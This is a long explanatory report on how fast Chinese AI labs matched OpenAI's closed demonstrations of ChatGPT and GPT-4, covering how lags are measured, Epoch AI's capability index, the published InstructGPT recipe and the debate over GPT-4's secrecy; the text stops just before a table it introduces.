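# Closed frontier AI demonstrations and how quickly Chinese labs matched them

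## What a closed demonstration reveals and how a lag is measured

In a closed demonstration, a developer publicly shows a new AI capability but withholds the model and most of the method behind it. The American company OpenAI gave two well-known demonstrations of this kind, of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the reasoning model o1 in September 2024. Chinese laboratories soon had similar products, although OpenAI had published little about how it trained either system. Companies deciding what to publish and governments hoping to keep a technological lead both have a stake in how much time a lab gains when it shows a result but hides the method.

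### How a lab makes a model, and what it can hide

Chatbots and reasoning models both start out as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict text. Its billions of adjustable numbers are called parameters or weights. Engineers run trillions of words of web pages, books and code through the network. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). The finished network can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it is a poor assistant because a likely continuation of a question may be another question.

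Post-training covers everything the lab does after that. For a chatbot, people write example conversations and the lab trains the network further on them, a step called fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The network produces several answers, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. For a chat assistant, the reward often comes from a second network trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. For a reasoning model, the scoring can be much simpler. The network writes a long chain of thought before answering, say, a mathematics problem, and a program checks the final answer. Over many problems, the kinds of working that lead to correct answers become more probable.

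The recipe is the information someone else would need to repeat all this, and a lab can keep back any part of it. From the base-model stage it can hide the architecture (how large the network is and how its layers connect), the data and the rules for filtering them, and the amount of computing power. From post-training it can hide the example conversations, the practice problems, the reward, and the learning algorithm and its settings. It can also hide the weights, which would let outsiders run the model without knowing the recipe. Finally, it can hide which ideas failed, since failures leave no trace in the product. A follower then has to run its own experiments to find out. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives some idea of how much computing power that takes. It reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI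 still use much more for experiments than for their final training runs.

Finally, a lab can withhold the result by telling nobody that the model exists. Openness therefore has several separate dimensions. Before any of the events discussed here, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, each of which is a matter of degree. In those terms, a closed demonstration is open about a capability but closed, or nearly so, about the science, code and data that produced it.

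### What the audience learns anyway

Revealing that a capability exists gives others information, even if nothing else is disclosed. Bostrom's earlier paper *Information Hazards* argues that the "mere demonstration" that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone will build another. The paper adds that a general idea may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and that drawing attention to an idea can matter even when it has already been published.

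This existence proof may help an AI lab most by removing a risk. Before the demonstration, a research director who assigns fifty people to an approach may be wasting a year of their time. Afterwards, the director knows that the goal is reachable with something like current hardware. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which other labs see one lab's breakthrough, realise that they can do it too and pour effort in. The name refers to the running barrier that other athletes broke soon after Roger Bannister did in 1954.

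The demonstration usually reveals more than the fact that something is possible. A launch announcement tends to name the general family of method, and a product's price and speed hint at how much computation each answer takes, so the follower knows roughly which approach to try. Commercial success shows that the approach can make money, which makes funding easier to get. If the model is on sale, the follower can also buy its outputs and train on them, a practice known as distillation.

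Epoch AI gives an example from biology of how far a capable team can get with a rough description of a method. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, came out before the paper explaining it. A small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 worked end to end from aligned protein sequences, and that it used attention (a standard network component) and a module that respects rotations in space. It did not know the specific architecture, the loss functions or the training innovations. RoseTTAFold was clearly less accurate, scoring about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. This is good evidence that a short description of a method can help a great deal, but weaker evidence that merely knowing a result is possible does, because the team knew more than that.

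Nor would full disclosure have brought the delay down to zero. Bostrom noted that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so that its originator may enjoy a spell of effective monopoly even when the idea is free to all. In the case of language models, Epoch AI points out, a company that instantly knew how to reproduce a rival's innovations would still have to carry out a new training run, which might take three months. It follows that a lag is not the same thing as the time secrecy bought. That quantity is a difference:

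time gained by withholding = lag with the recipe hidden − lag had the lab published the recipe

Only one of the two terms on the right is observable for a given model. The other must be guessed, or estimated by comparison with a different model whose developer did publish.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The value of the observable term depends on how it is defined. The first-reply lag is the time from a demonstration to the first follower's product of the same kind, whatever its quality. The parity lag is the time from a demonstration until a follower's model first scores as well on a stated measure. RoseTTAFold appeared about seven months after AlphaFold 2 was demonstrated, which sets the first-reply lag, but it did not match AlphaFold 2's structural accuracy, so the parity lag was longer. People who say that a follower "caught up in months" often mean the first reply, while people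 who say that the leader "is still ahead" mean parity, so both can be right about the same pair of models.

Each lag also depends on which event starts the clock. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. A model that matched o3 on 1 December 2025 would be more than eleven months behind the announcement and seven and a half behind the release. The announcement is the better starting point for measuring how rivals respond to learning that something is possible. The release is better if the follower needed to use the product, study it or buy its outputs. Either measure can be too short if rivals hear of a project before it is public. Bostrom names the movement of staff and interns as an important channel for ideas, and a rival that hears of a project in the spring and starts work at once will seem to have caught up faster than it did if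 the public launch comes in the autumn.

The date on which a follower catches up also depends on which event is counted. A follower may announce a model, open it to a few invited testers, release it to the public, and match the original's score only with a later version. A company that wants to look fast will cite the announcement. An outside evaluator will normally wait until it can test a model, and the testing may take a few more weeks.

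### Epoch AI's rule

The most systematic measurement of the American lead over China compares the two countries' best models on every day rather than at selected events. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general capability based on 41 benchmarks (standard tests), according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. An index is necessary because no single test spans the period from GPT-4 to the present. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a typical benchmark saturates within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them.

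*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the technical paper behind the index, borrows from the statistics of school examinations, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. Fitting all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together places every model on one scale, provided that enough models share enough tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, of August 2025, at 150. A model gets a score only if at least four of its benchmark results fall in the informative range between 10% and 90%. Twenty points in a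 little under fourteen months comes to about one and a half points a month, a handy conversion, though progress comes in jumps.

Epoch AI measures the lag by taking the best Chinese score on a given day and finding how long ago the best American model last scored at or below it. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Release date (invented) | Country | Model | Score (invented) |
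|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | US | A | 100 |
| 1 March | China | W | 100 |
| 1 May | US | B | 110 |
| 1 September | US | C | 120 |
| 1 December | China | X | 109 |

On 30 November, the best Chinese score is still W's 100. The best American model was last at that level on 30 April, the day before B came out, so the gap is seven months. The next day, X comes out with a score of 109, which counts as equal to B's 110. B was the best American model until C came out on 1 September, so the gap drops to three months. If X had scored 108, two points below B, it would not have counted as equal and the gap would have stayed at seven months.

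The daily gap grows by one day every day until a Chinese model matches an American one, and then it falls. Its peak is the parity lag of the American model that has just been matched. In the example, B came out on 1 May and X matched it on 1 December, so the gap peaked at seven months. An average over all days also includes the lower values between peaks, so it tends to be below the typical parity lag.

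Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the frontier by a mean of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14 (the time it took to match GPT-4). Every frontier model in those years was American. Seven months is the best single figure for how far behind China typically was, but it is not the average time a Chinese lab took to match a particular closed demonstration. Because the index combines mathematics, coding and much else, it also cannot show when one new ability, such as long reasoning, arrived.

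### Where the measurement goes wrong

If a follower tunes its models to public benchmarks more than the leader does, its scores will overstate its general ability and the lag will look too short. There is decent evidence that this happens. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download, including nearly all the leading Chinese systems) four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found the same pattern in a single model. It placed DeepSeek V4 about two months behind the frontier on the tests its Chinese developer had chosen to report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's own suite, which the agency had fixed in advance. Private tests, however, can make the lag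 look too long. Evaluators who want to keep the questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and *How far behind are open models* warns that faulty hosting can lower the scores.

A model's release date does not show when it was developed. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, which makes the public gap smaller than the real one. Followers have unreleased models too. Epoch AI repeats a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement, though its first public one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out more than five months after the announcement. The report is weak evidence, but if the two-week figure is even roughly right, most of that public lag came from building and launching a product, and very little from working out the method.

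The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, among the best Chinese models of 2025, a score of 145.28, with an uncertainty interval from 139.81 to 153.20. That range is far wider than the one-point tolerance and includes GPT-5's score. Small revisions can therefore change the lag a lot. The same page lists DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, at 144.60, more than two points below o3 at 146.76. In 2026 Epoch AI re-estimated the index with more data. Neither model had changed, but DeepSeek-V3.2 now scored 146.46 and o3 147.27, a tie under the one-point rule. With the old scores, the rule puts China about seven and a half months behind on DeepSeek-V3.2's release date. With the new ones, the lag is a little under four months, because the first American model that China had not matched under the rule is now GPT-5, released in August.

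The measured lag also depends on what counts as "equal". In its 2026 comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI counts a match when the follower scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamplings, which gives an average lag of four months. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average to six months. The October 2025 version of the comparison estimated a lag of three and a half months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Differences of a month or two between published lags are therefore seldom worth disputing.

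A gap can also look small in points but large in months. Stanford University's AI Index found that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7% by March 2026, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Only weeks later, CAISI put the lag at eight months. The size of a gap in points depends on the test. On a set of competition mathematics problems where both models were near the maximum score, CAISI had DeepSeek V4 three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 97% against 100%. On a non-public test of abstract reasoning, it was 33 points behind. The gap also depends on a benchmark's slope in the ECI formula. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a rise in capability from 145 to 150 adds ten percentage points on one benchmark and 24 on another of equal difficulty. Months are easier to compare across tests and suit a question about time, but the same lag represents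 a larger difference in capability when the frontier is moving fast.

At any moment, nobody has matched some of the leader's models, so their parity lags are unfinished. Averaging only the finished lags by the date of the original demonstration makes recent lags look too short, because the slower catch-ups have not happened yet. *How far behind are open models* avoids this by assigning each gap to the day the follower closed it. The result describes how old the follower's level is today, but does not predict how long today's best model will stay unmatched.

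Prediction requires knowing where the follower's ability came from, which a lag does not measure. On the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. A follower relying on its own research can have the same seven-month lag as one training on the leader's outputs. If the leader stopped releasing models, the first could carry on much as before, while the second would lose some of its training data.

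## ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, free of charge. It explained the model in one blog post, published no research paper, and did not say how large the model was. OpenAI (2022) said it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT", its earlier model, with slight differences in how it collected the data. It had described InstructGPT in detail in March of that year, so Chinese labs had most of the post-training recipe before ChatGPT came out, though they knew far less about the base model.

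### The recipe OpenAI had already published

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, and taught it to follow instructions in three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a number r. Its training minimises the average of

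−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the contractor preferred, and y₂ is the answer the contractor ranked lower. Under this formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred.

The third step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the weights to increase the average of

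r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer and π₀ is the probability that the model from the first step assigned to it. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting away from that earlier model. Without it, the network can learn to write odd text that happens to score well, since the reward model is reliable only on answers like the ones people ranked. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary next-word prediction, which prevented most of the decline they had seen on standard language tests.

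Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The method also needed little computation. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each of which is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The two training runs that turned it into the largest InstructGPT took about 65 together, less than 2% as much, so anyone with a comparable base model could get enough computing power to try the method.

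Ouyang and colleagues also reported approaches that had not worked. Training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, so they used one with 6 billion. When they shuffled all the ranked pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed each prompt's pairs as one batch. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks that another lab might have tried as a shortcut. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models almost four times out of five, probably because customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and the public collections were largely tasks with easily checked answers.

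OpenAI described two changes for ChatGPT. First, its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model, and OpenAI added the old InstructGPT data after converting it into dialogue. Second, for the rankings, OpenAI took messages from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, generated several alternatives to each and had the trainers put them in order. The table compares what OpenAI published about each system.

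| Ingredient | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | "GPT-3.5 series", size not given |
| Computation for the base model | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | Not given |
| Written examples | About 13,000 prompts | New conversations plus the InstructGPT data, number not given |
| Human rankings | About 33,000 prompts | Number not given |
| Contractors | About 40 | Number not given |
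| Reward model | 6 billion parameters | Size not given |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO, with the full objective | PPO, "several iterations", no settings |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |

OpenAI was thus fairly open about ChatGPT's algorithm, vague about its conversation data and closed about its base model. Outsiders guessed at the missing numbers. Fudan University's news item *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023) lists ChatGPT as having 175 billion parameters. That is the published size of GPT-3, not a number OpenAI gave for ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3.5 took 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about eight times as many as GPT-3, but marks the figure as speculative.

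The launch revealed more about what people wanted than about what was technically possible. OpenAI had been selling access to InstructGPT since January 2022, so attentive customers already knew that a language model could follow instructions. Few people could have known how many users a free chat window would attract. In the May 2023 slides *从千亿模型 GLM-130B到ChatGLM的一点尝试*, Yuxiao Dong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, put traffic to the ChatGPT site at 1.8 billion visits in April, compared with 1.3 billion for Microsoft's search engine Bing, which had opened in 2009 (Dong, 2023).

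### The first Chinese chatbots

Fudan University was the first in China to release a chatbot like ChatGPT. *Fudan University Releases China's First ChatGPT-Like Bot for Public Testing* (Qian, 2023) dates the release of MOSS, built by Professor Qiu Xipeng's group, to 20 February 2023, 82 days after ChatGPT. MOSS could converse, write programs and answer questions, but it crashed within hours because far more people tried it than the group had expected. In an apology quoted in Arab News' *China Fudan University team apologises after ChatGPT-style platform crashes hours after launch*, the team said that an academic lab like theirs could not produce a model close to ChatGPT in ability. A journalist who managed to use MOSS found that it was better at English than at Chinese.

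Zhipu AI, a company with close ties to Tsinghua, responded next. On 14 March, 104 days after ChatGPT's release, it put ChatGLM-130B, a chatbot with 130 billion parameters, on a website for testing. The same day, it released ChatGLM-6B, a version with 6.2 billion parameters that anyone could download. According to Hugging Face's *ChatGLM-6B* page, the smaller model could run on a consumer graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. Dong counted two million downloads by late May.

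The small model was popular but weak. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model scored 25.2% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge on which guessing would earn 25%. It solved 1.5% of the primary-school mathematics problems in GSM8K and none of the programming problems in HumanEval. These scores may be too low. Zeng and colleagues also write that the next version, ChatGLM2-6B, improved on MMLU by 23%, and since that version scored 45.2%, the original should have scored about 37%. They probably tested the first model in two different ways. Either way, it was far from a general substitute for ChatGPT, though Zhipu improved its small models quickly. By late October, the base model of the third generation scored 61.4% on MMLU and 72.3% on GSM8K.

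Baidu, China's largest search company, presented Ernie Bot on 16 March, 106 days after ChatGPT's release. Its chief executive, Robin Li, showed it naming a company, writing a business newsletter and composing a poem, but did not use it live. Investors were disappointed, and Baidu's shares fell sharply (Fortune, 2023). At first only people with an invitation could use the bot. Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* describes tests in which it had a good command of Chinese but made factual errors. Baptista's *Baidu's Ernie writes poems but says it has insufficient information on Xi* reports that it could produce Tang dynasty-style poems and pictures of flowers within seconds, but declined to answer questions about President Xi Jinping. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, followed with Tongyi Qianwen in April.

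Three chatbots followed ChatGPT within 106 days, but Zhipu, at least, had started work before ChatGPT's release. Zeng and colleagues had finished training the base model, GLM-130B, in July 2022, aiming to match GPT-3, and had then begun tuning it to follow instructions. They write that ChatGPT "further motivated" them to align their models using human examples and reinforcement learning. Zhipu's 104 days therefore cover only the last part of the work, which was writing example conversations, fine-tuning on them and building a website.

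The timing is still informative. The InstructGPT recipe had been public for about eight months when ChatGPT appeared, but no well-known Chinese chatbot had been built with it. Several appeared within four months of the demonstration. Zhipu's own account suggests that the demonstration affected how urgent the work seemed more than it affected what the engineers knew. Another explanation is that suitable base models had only just become available, since GLM-130B was released in August 2022, and that similar chatbots would have followed in 2023 anyway. The demonstration and the new base models probably both contributed, and one case is not enough to separate their effects.

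### When a Chinese model matched GPT-3.5

Yi-34B, from the start-up 01.AI, was the first Chinese model to match GPT-3.5 on the ECI. Epoch AI scores it at 117.26, against 116.62 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version OpenAI sold to developers. 01.AI released Yi-34B on 2 November 2023, so the parity lag was 337 days, or about eleven months. The highest-scoring Chinese model before that was Alibaba's Qwen-14B, from late September, at 111.82. It was nearly five points short of GPT-3.5 Turbo, outside Epoch AI's one-point tolerance.

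The date of 2 November is uncertain for two reasons. The uncertainty intervals for GPT-3.5 Turbo (105.78 to 121.73), Yi-34B (108.22 to 122.34) and Qwen-14B (99.59 to 117.97) all overlap, so Qwen-14B may already have drawn level, or Yi-34B may still have been behind. The versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in Epoch AI's data also date from June 2023 onwards, so the comparison does not directly test the model that ChatGPT used in November 2022. If that model was weaker, a Chinese model may have matched it earlier.

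Yi-34B was also a base model when it was released. 01.AI published the chat version on 22 November, and Epoch AI gives both versions a single score. Someone who wanted a Chinese assistant as capable as GPT-3.5 needed the chat version, so for them the lag was 357 days. A week later, DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese lab, released a chat model with 67 billion parameters. It has no ECI score, so the index cannot show whether it also matched GPT-3.5.

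Baidu put the date much earlier. In June 2023 it said that Ernie had surpassed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chatbot in general abilities (Fortune, 2023). Citing a test by a state newspaper, Baidu also said that Ernie beat the newer GPT-4 at several Chinese-language skills. A company's claims about its own product are weak evidence, especially when others cannot easily repeat the test. But the claim need not conflict with the ECI date, because a model trained with plenty of Chinese text could well have been the better assistant for a user in Beijing months before any Chinese model matched GPT-3.5 across a broad set of benchmarks.

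| Event | Date | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan University opens MOSS | 20 February 2023 | 82 |
| Zhipu AI releases ChatGLM | 14 March 2023 | 104 |
| Baidu presents Ernie Bot to invited users | 16 March 2023 | 106 |
| Baidu says Ernie has passed the GPT-3.5 chatbot | June 2023 | 183 to 212 |
| Baidu and others open chatbots to everyone in China | 31 August 2023 | 274 |
| Yi-34B matches GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ECI | 2 November 2023 | 337 |

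Chinese labs took between under three months and about eleven months to match ChatGPT, depending on whether a match means a similar product, a product open to everybody or a similar general score. Eleven months is longer than the seven-month average for 2023 to 2025, even though OpenAI had published more about how it made ChatGPT than it would about its later models.

### What slowed the followers down

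Chinese researchers said openly that they were behind. Dong's slides state several times that the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed that a "代差", a gap of a whole generation, remained in their research on large models. Later slides from Tsinghua University (2023) repeat the statement word for word. In Dong's account, OpenAI had built a base model with over a hundred billion parameters, fine-tuned it on instructions and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dong compared the three stages to reading books, going to school and learning to fit into society.

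Pretraining was probably the largest obstacle. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. GLM-130B had 130 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, which gives about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, the same as GPT-3 and about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-3.5. Zhipu was therefore applying a copy of OpenAI's 2022 post-training to a base model on the scale of OpenAI's 2020 one. Dong's first proposal for the next stage was more training, on the grounds that most large models were undertrained.

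Building such a base model also took practical skill that the InstructGPT paper did not teach. Tsinghua University says its GLM-130B team "significantly underestimated the technical difficulties" of training at this size. Hardware failed at random, gradients exploded (the weight adjustments grew out of control) and the software ran out of memory. According to Dong, the project took eight months, but the final training run lasted only from 6 May to 3 July 2022. The team spent most of the eight months making training stable enough for a run to finish. A lab that began the same work in December 2022 and moved at the same pace would have had its base model in the summer of 2023, with post-training still to come. That fits the release of Yi-34B in November fairly well.

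Chips are also a plausible cause, but the evidence from this period is less clear. Dong's slides list the American ban on selling Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors to China as part of the background. The MOSS team said it lacked computing power, both for serving visitors and for developing the model. The GLM-130B run took about two months. At the same speed, a run on the estimated scale of GPT-3.5 would have taken about 16 months, and more chips would have shortened it. But the ban cannot explain why GLM-130B was on the scale of GPT-3, because the team finished that run before the United States imposed the controls in October 2022. Yi-34B also matched GPT-3.5 using 6.1 × 10²³ operations, less than a quarter of the estimate for GPT-3.5. By late 2023, a follower could partly make up for a shortage of chips with better data and training methods.

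Chinese labs had several problems with training data. Pandaily's *Fudan University Team Introduces ChatGPT-like Model MOSS* reports that Chinese text made up less than 0.1% of the training data for the January 2023 version of MOSS. When a student asked that version a question in Chinese, it answered correctly in English. Jiemian's *Fudan University’s chatbot crashes hours after launch* reports that the team also blamed the state of Chinese content online. Lauren Hurcombe, a technology lawyer, argued that regulation and censorship left Chinese firms with "much less data" than their Western competitors (Euronews, 2023). She may be right about Chinese sources, but Chinese labs could also train on English, which made up half of GLM-130B's training text. Censorship is also a much better explanation for a chatbot's refusal to discuss Xi Jinping than for a chatbot's failure at arithmetic.

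Good conversation data was scarcer than text. OpenAI had a stream of real requests from its paying customers, while Zeng and colleagues explain that the prompts and answers for the first ChatGLM models came mostly from the developers. This handicap could be overcome, since OpenAI had also started by asking its contractors to make up prompts. Labs following OpenAI could also fine-tune their models on ChatGPT's answers.

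Zhipu was slower to adopt reinforcement learning, although OpenAI had published the equations. Dong's slides label both ChatGLM models as products of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But Zeng and colleagues, in a later and more detailed account, say that ChatGLM-6B relied mostly on supervised fine-tuning, and that they were only starting to examine how to apply reinforcement learning effectively while preparing the large model. If so, the first Chinese competitors appeared quickly partly because supervised fine-tuning, the simplest step in OpenAI's method, was enough to make something that looked like ChatGPT.

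Regulation delayed public access to Chinese chatbots more than it delayed their development. New Chinese rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and required companies to get approval before launching a chatbot to the public, CoinGeek reported. According to DW's *China*, the rules also required chatbots to "adhere to the core values of socialism". The first approvals came quickly, and on 31 August Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu AI, SenseTime, MiniMax, Baichuan and two research institutes opened their models to everyone (Fan, 2023, *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models*). This was 168 days after Baidu presented Ernie Bot.

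That wait may also have held back the models. OpenAI had made ChatGPT free in order to learn from its users, and by the end of August it had been collecting their reactions for nine months. Until then, Baidu could learn only from invited testers and business customers. When the approval came, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies told clients that Ernie Bot could now improve "on user feedback", according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

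## GPT-4, March 2023

OpenAI had already published most of the method behind ChatGPT, but it withheld the method behind GPT-4, which it released on 14 March 2023. The 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explicitly declines to describe the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". GPT-4 is the clearest case of deliberate withholding because OpenAI stated that it was withholding these details and why.

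### Competition first, safety later

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the main reason for withholding details of GPT-4 was competition, as OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate the model quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*). He told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" but would become one as models grew more capable of harm (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). In the same interview, he said "Flat out, we were wrong" when asked why OpenAI had abandoned the openness it promised at its founding in 2015.

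Many researchers were unhappy. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI argued that people could not tell where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what data it was trained on, and compared it to a self-driving car that had never encountered snow. William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, accepted the business case but asked how outsiders were supposed to suggest fixes. Sutskever told Vincent that there was "merit" in the idea that wider study makes models safer, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but did not think a company should make such decisions alone.

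Other objections concerned science and the law. Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* reports that Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face said it was hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. The computational linguist Anna Rogers, quoted by Willison (2023), proposed that reviewers stop requiring comparisons with models that are not open and reasonably reproducible. Schmidt suspected that a third motive for the secrecy was to avoid lawsuits, since authors and artists find it harder to sue over training data they cannot see. Sutskever said OpenAI hid the data for much the same reason as the number of parameters, but did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material.

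Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, objected to OpenAI's secrecy, writing that others with the resources could do what OpenAI was doing and that the company was only protecting its place in the market. If Riedl was right, rivals with enough chips should have caught up without the withheld details, and the secrecy should have done little more than delay them.

OpenAI's practice of withholding technical details has since become normal. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or dataset sizes, and developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code.

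### What OpenAI revealed and what leaked

Rivals could still learn from the technical report that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and that OpenAI had trained it on public and licensed data and then improved it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It scored 86.4% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5, and placed around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had placed around the bottom 10%. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model did as well on average as the finished one, so a rival could conclude that most of the improvement on such tests had come from a better base model. OpenAI staff told Kahn that the model's larger size and dataset seemed to explain part of its better accuracy, and that post-training had taken about six months.

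OpenAI also showed that it could predict the result of a very large training run from small ones. It fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the final loss (the average of −log p for the next token), C is the computation used in training, and c is the loss that no amount of computation removes. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows. OpenAI fitted the curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and it predicted GPT-4's loss accurately. This was valuable news for anyone wondering whether to pay for a run of that size. But the graph measures computation in units of GPT-4's own total, so a reader cannot tell from it how large the run was.

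*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written that same month, tried to estimate GPT-4's size from the losses in OpenAI's graph and older published scaling laws. It estimates that an ordinary model would have needed about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens to reach those losses. The paper describes a mixture of experts with about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens as more realistic. In a mixture of experts, large parts of the network consist of parallel blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, which saves computation. The two parameter estimates differ by a factor of about 15, so the graph alone gave little indication of GPT-4's size.

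In July, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a more detailed account in a paid report, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Its details soon leaked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which handled each token. Klu, a software vendor, repeats the leaked training figures in *Everything We Know About GPT-4*: 13 trillion tokens, about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, 90 to 100 days and 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations.

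These numbers are consistent with each other. At six operations per parameter per token, two experts and 13 trillion tokens give 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the parts of the network that every token passes through would add more. The chips would have been running at about a third of their rated speed, which is typical for a run of this size. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and rates the estimate "likely". But the accounts may all come from the same few people, and OpenAI did not confirm them.

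SemiAnalysis used public information to argue that only part of GPT-4's network could be active at a time. It calculated that a machine with eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips could not run an ordinary trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens a second, yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips for six cents per thousand tokens. The argument is sound if GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, but a much smaller ordinary model would also have been fast and cheap. The leak is probably reliable about the type of model and the rough scale of the training run, but less so about details such as the number of layers.

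Patel and Wong thought OpenAI was keeping the architecture closed because others could replicate it. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, among others, to match GPT-4 "in the near term".

### Chinese claims and independent scores

In May 2023, the best American models led the best Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, according to the AI Index figures in The Next Web. But in October, seven months after GPT-4's release, Baidu launched Ernie 4.0 and said it was as good as GPT-4. Zhipu AI launched GLM-4 in January 2024, ten months after GPT-4, and presented it as close to GPT-4's level.

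Epoch AI has no score for either model, so the ECI cannot be used to check the two companies' claims. Baidu's claim calls for caution because the company had said in June 2023 that it beat the GPT-3.5 chatbot, months before any Chinese model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo on the index. Zhipu's claim is easier to check because Zeng and colleagues later published GLM-4's results on named tests, though these were the developer's own results.

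DeepSeek-V2, released on 7 May 2024, was the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 on the ECI. The table gives Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates for GPT-4 and some later models.

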